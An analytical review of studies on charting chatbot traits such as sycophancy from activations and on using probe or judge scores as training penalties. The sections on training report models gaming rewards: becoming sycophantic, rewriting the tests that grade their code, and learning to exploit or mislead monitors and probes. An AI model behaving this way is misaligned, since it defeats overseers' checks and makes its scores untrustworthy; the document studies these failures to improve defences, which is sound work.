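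Each of the eight traits has two labels, such as "sycophantic" and "honest". No prompt scored above zero for "toxic", so the researchers left that label out. On 11 of the other 15 labels, people's average prediction differed significantly from the average score. They overestimated how empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest their chatbots would be, and underestimated how sycophantic they would be. For sycophancy, Cohen's d was −0.42, meaning that predictions were too low by an average of 0.42 times the standard deviation of the individual errors.

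With 15 tests, a few could be significant by chance, but nine of the 11 significant results remain so after a strict correction for this. Still, on all 15 labels, people who predicted more of a trait tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68 for "empathetic".

### Misjudged on which scale?

The study compares predictions with scores computed from the system prompts, not with ratings of what the chatbots wrote. The size of each error therefore depends on how the researchers scaled the scores. Suppose someone predicts a sycophancy of 0.4, and their prompt has a raw score of 3. Dividing by the highest synthetic score gives a different result for each possible maximum:

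3 / 6 = 0.5, 3 / 7.5 = 0.4, 3 / 10 = 0.3

The same person underestimates sycophancy in the first case, gets it exactly right in the second and overestimates it in the third. The maximum comes from a single prompt, so it could easily have been different. The correlations are better evidence than the gaps, because they don't depend on the maximum.

A misplaced zero could also explain some of the errors. On three scales, people significantly misjudged both labels:

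| Overestimated | d | Underestimated | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.06 | Sycophantic | −0.42 |
| Funny | 1.04 | Serious | −1.82 |
| Casual | 1.06 | Formal | −0.35 |

If neutral prompts score as slightly sycophantic, for example, designers will seem to have made both errors on the sycophancy scale. The same pattern would appear for honesty and sycophancy if designers were too optimistic about their own chatbots, and we can't use the study to tell the two explanations apart.

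Karny and colleagues are also concerned that the ratings were too coarse. People rated each trait from 0 to 10, with one label at each end, which leaves only about five steps per label. Converting the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than people intended. The researchers acknowledge that people may be better calibrated than the results suggest.

The study shows that people's expectations differed from the numbers on the chart. To find out whether people misjudged their chatbots, researchers could ask each person to predict how their chatbot would answer ten specific messages, then compare the predictions with the chatbot's answers.

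### More trust without better prediction

After the chat, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 on a 7-point scale, against 5.13 for those who had not (p = .042, d = 0.46). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.92 points. The chart group had also reported slightly, but not significantly, more trust before seeing the chart, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much their trust changed (p = .437).

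The chart had no detectable effect on the other main outcomes. People who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't. The two groups' final prompts had similar trait scores, and people who saw the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Because the groups were small, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fairly large effect (about d = 0.63) but could have missed smaller ones. Participants also didn't predict the traits again after seeing the chart, so the study measured whether it made them more confident in their predictions, but not whether it made them more accurate.

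Participants still rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the prompt scored low on them, and then received false information from the chatbot. The chart is meant to predict behavior like this, but one case could be a coincidence.

More trust benefits users only if the chatbot deserves it. Someone who trusts a sycophantic chatbot more is more likely to follow its advice, so the chart leaves them worse off if it doesn't help them notice flattery. Karny and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that the chart builds trust by showing how prompts affect the model, and that transparency can support informed consent even when it doesn't give users control. Their argument would be stronger if the people who saw the chart had become better informed.

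Research on other AI tools suggests that a colourful chart of a chatbot's "neural activations" could easily make users rely on the chatbot more, whatever the chart shows. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence, so merely having an explanation increased their reliance on the AI. To test whether charts have the same effect, researchers could give some participants a chart made from someone else's prompt. If their trust rises as much as that of participants who see a chart of their own prompt, the chart's content isn't the reason.

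Telling people about a tool's limits may matter more than how much the tool shows them. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 418 people in the UK judged an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. The experiment compared people's trust with how well the system performed on the cases they saw. Only one of the introductions tested reliably affected how closely trust in individual predictions matched performance. It warned that small changes to an image, such as rotation or blurring, could greatly change the result. Experience with 15 cases did not steadily improve the match. A trait chart could carry a similar warning that shortening a prompt can change the score even if the chatbot behaves the same.

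### Training against a score

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. A developer who wants less sycophancy can subtract a sycophancy score from the reward:

new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score can come from an LLM judge or a probe. Either way, training rewards the model for lowering the score, which it can do by becoming less sycophantic or by changing in ways that lower the score without reducing sycophancy.

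Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried a mild version of this. They trained a linear probe to detect sycophancy in the activations of a reward model, a separate model that rates replies, and used the probe's score to lower the reward for sycophantic replies. Another model, OpenChat-3.5, then wrote up to 32 pieces of feedback on a poem, and they kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem when they used the original reward, but less when they added the probe penalty. Selecting among replies doesn't change the model that writes them, so OpenChat-3.5 couldn't learn to evade the probe.

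Wong, Engels and Nanda ran a much harder test in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B to answer patients' questions, repeating each experiment with ten random seeds. Each question ended with the patient suggesting a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. The model became more sycophantic even though correct answers earned more. It also used more phrases like "You're absolutely right", although the reward didn't directly favour them.

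Penalising replies that a probe flagged did not reduce sycophancy. The researchers then made the probe flag more replies, used easier questions, and dropped flagged replies from training instead of penalising them. With these changes, sycophancy was 22.4 percentage points lower than without any monitor, about the same rate as when the reward gave no credit for agreeing with the patient, but accuracy fell by 1.2 points. A more capable LLM judge, with similar changes, reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy. A probe can therefore help, but here its only advantage over a good judge was perhaps lower cost.

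In a coding task, Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its usefulness during training. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate. A real monitor makes the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly, so a model can learn to exploit them, which it can't do with random mistakes. A high AUROC on a fixed set of replies is therefore not enough to show that a trait direction will make a good reward.

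They also compared the probe's scores on the same replies using activations from the trained model and from the original one. This shows whether training has changed the text or the way the model represents it. Suppose the average sycophancy score falls from 6 to 2 during training, but the new replies score 5 when the original model processes them. One point of the fall comes from the new text and three from changes in how the model represents it. In the coding task, penalties based on a probe changed how the model represents text, while dropping flagged replies did not.

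### Two cases where it worked better

The probe that Wong and colleagues used was a small neural network rather than a single direction. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used an ordinary difference in means, though for cheating instead of sycophancy. They let models rewrite the tests that graded their code, and built a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with coding. They then used the shortcut score to reduce the reward, either by subtracting a penalty or by multiplying the reward by a smaller factor:

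| Rate of cheating after training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Penalty from an LLM judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Shortcut score, subtracted | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Shortcut score, multiplied | 24.9% | 15.1% |

This is good evidence that training against a single direction can change behaviour, because the rate of cheating is measured independently of the direction. Wu and Tang attribute the multiplied version's success to its form, but its penalty was also far harsher. A successful cheat earned 3.5. If its shortcut score was one standard deviation above its group's average, subtraction reduced the reward to 1.5 and multiplication reduced it to −1.6.

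*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct or retract its own false claims. The full system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model, but it also monitored the text as the model wrote it, inserted corrections and chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The trained model alone made 10 per cent fewer false claims. It made about as many claims in total as before (63.4 per answer against 63.6), so the reduction didn't come from making fewer claims. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for a judge with web search.

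During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could raise its reward only by changing its text. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probes. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this but acknowledge that it might appear with more training. They name sycophancy as a future application.

Combining a judge and a projection in one reward raises the problem of units again. Suppose the judge's penalty runs from 0 to 1 and the projection's penalty is in standard deviations. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation then raises the reward as much as lowering the judge's rating from 100 to 0. Training may concentrate on the projection because it offers more reward. Papadatos and Freedman avoided a similar imbalance by choosing λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward.

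Once a trait score is part of the reward, a lower score is no longer good evidence that the trait has decreased. The developer needs a measure that wasn't used in training, such as human ratings or a task with right answers.

### What a published score should state

Karny and colleagues suggest a standard label for chatbots, like the nutrition label on food. Such a label would need more than a name and a percentage. Yang and colleagues describe their sycophancy score for training data almost fully. The table compares their score for instruction-tuning data in OLMo 3 7B with the sycophancy score on the chart.

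| Item | Yang and colleagues | Karny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OLMo 3 7B, final version | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| Layer | 13 | 20 |
| Tokens used for the direction | Answer letter | Whole reply |
| Tokens scored | All the assistant's tokens, averaged | Last token of the system prompt |
| Contrast set | 450 questions, agreeing with the user against disagreeing | Replies to 40 questions under five pairs of system prompts |
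| Reference population | Sample of the model's training data | Synthetic prompts written to be extreme |
| Scale | Projection onto a vector of length 1, with the reference average at 0 | Share of the most extreme score |
| Error | +0.052, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.056 | None on the chart |

Yang and colleagues also warn against using their scores to compare different models, though the scores can be compared between stages of one model's training. They report the share of examples with unusually high scores as well as the average, because a few very sycophantic examples can have little effect on the average.

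Each item can change what the number means, and papers can get even the simple ones wrong. Wu and Tang write that they score each reply from the activation at the prompt's last token. But all replies to one prompt share that activation, so the score couldn't distinguish honest replies from cheating ones. They probably used the reply's last token, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which token to use.

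The narrow interval from Yang and colleagues shows that sampling error is small, so more data of the same kind would give nearly the same average. It doesn't show that the average measures sycophancy. Their highest-scoring datasets contain many words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track cheerfulness.

The most helpful margin of error for users would be one for the chatbot's behaviour, but the regression on requested levels gives only a rough idea of its size. With an R² of 0.56, the sycophancy score can predict the requested level, on a scale from 1 to 5, only to within nearly two levels either way. A prompt that appears to be at level 3 could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1 to just below 5, and a single percentage on a chart doesn't show that range.
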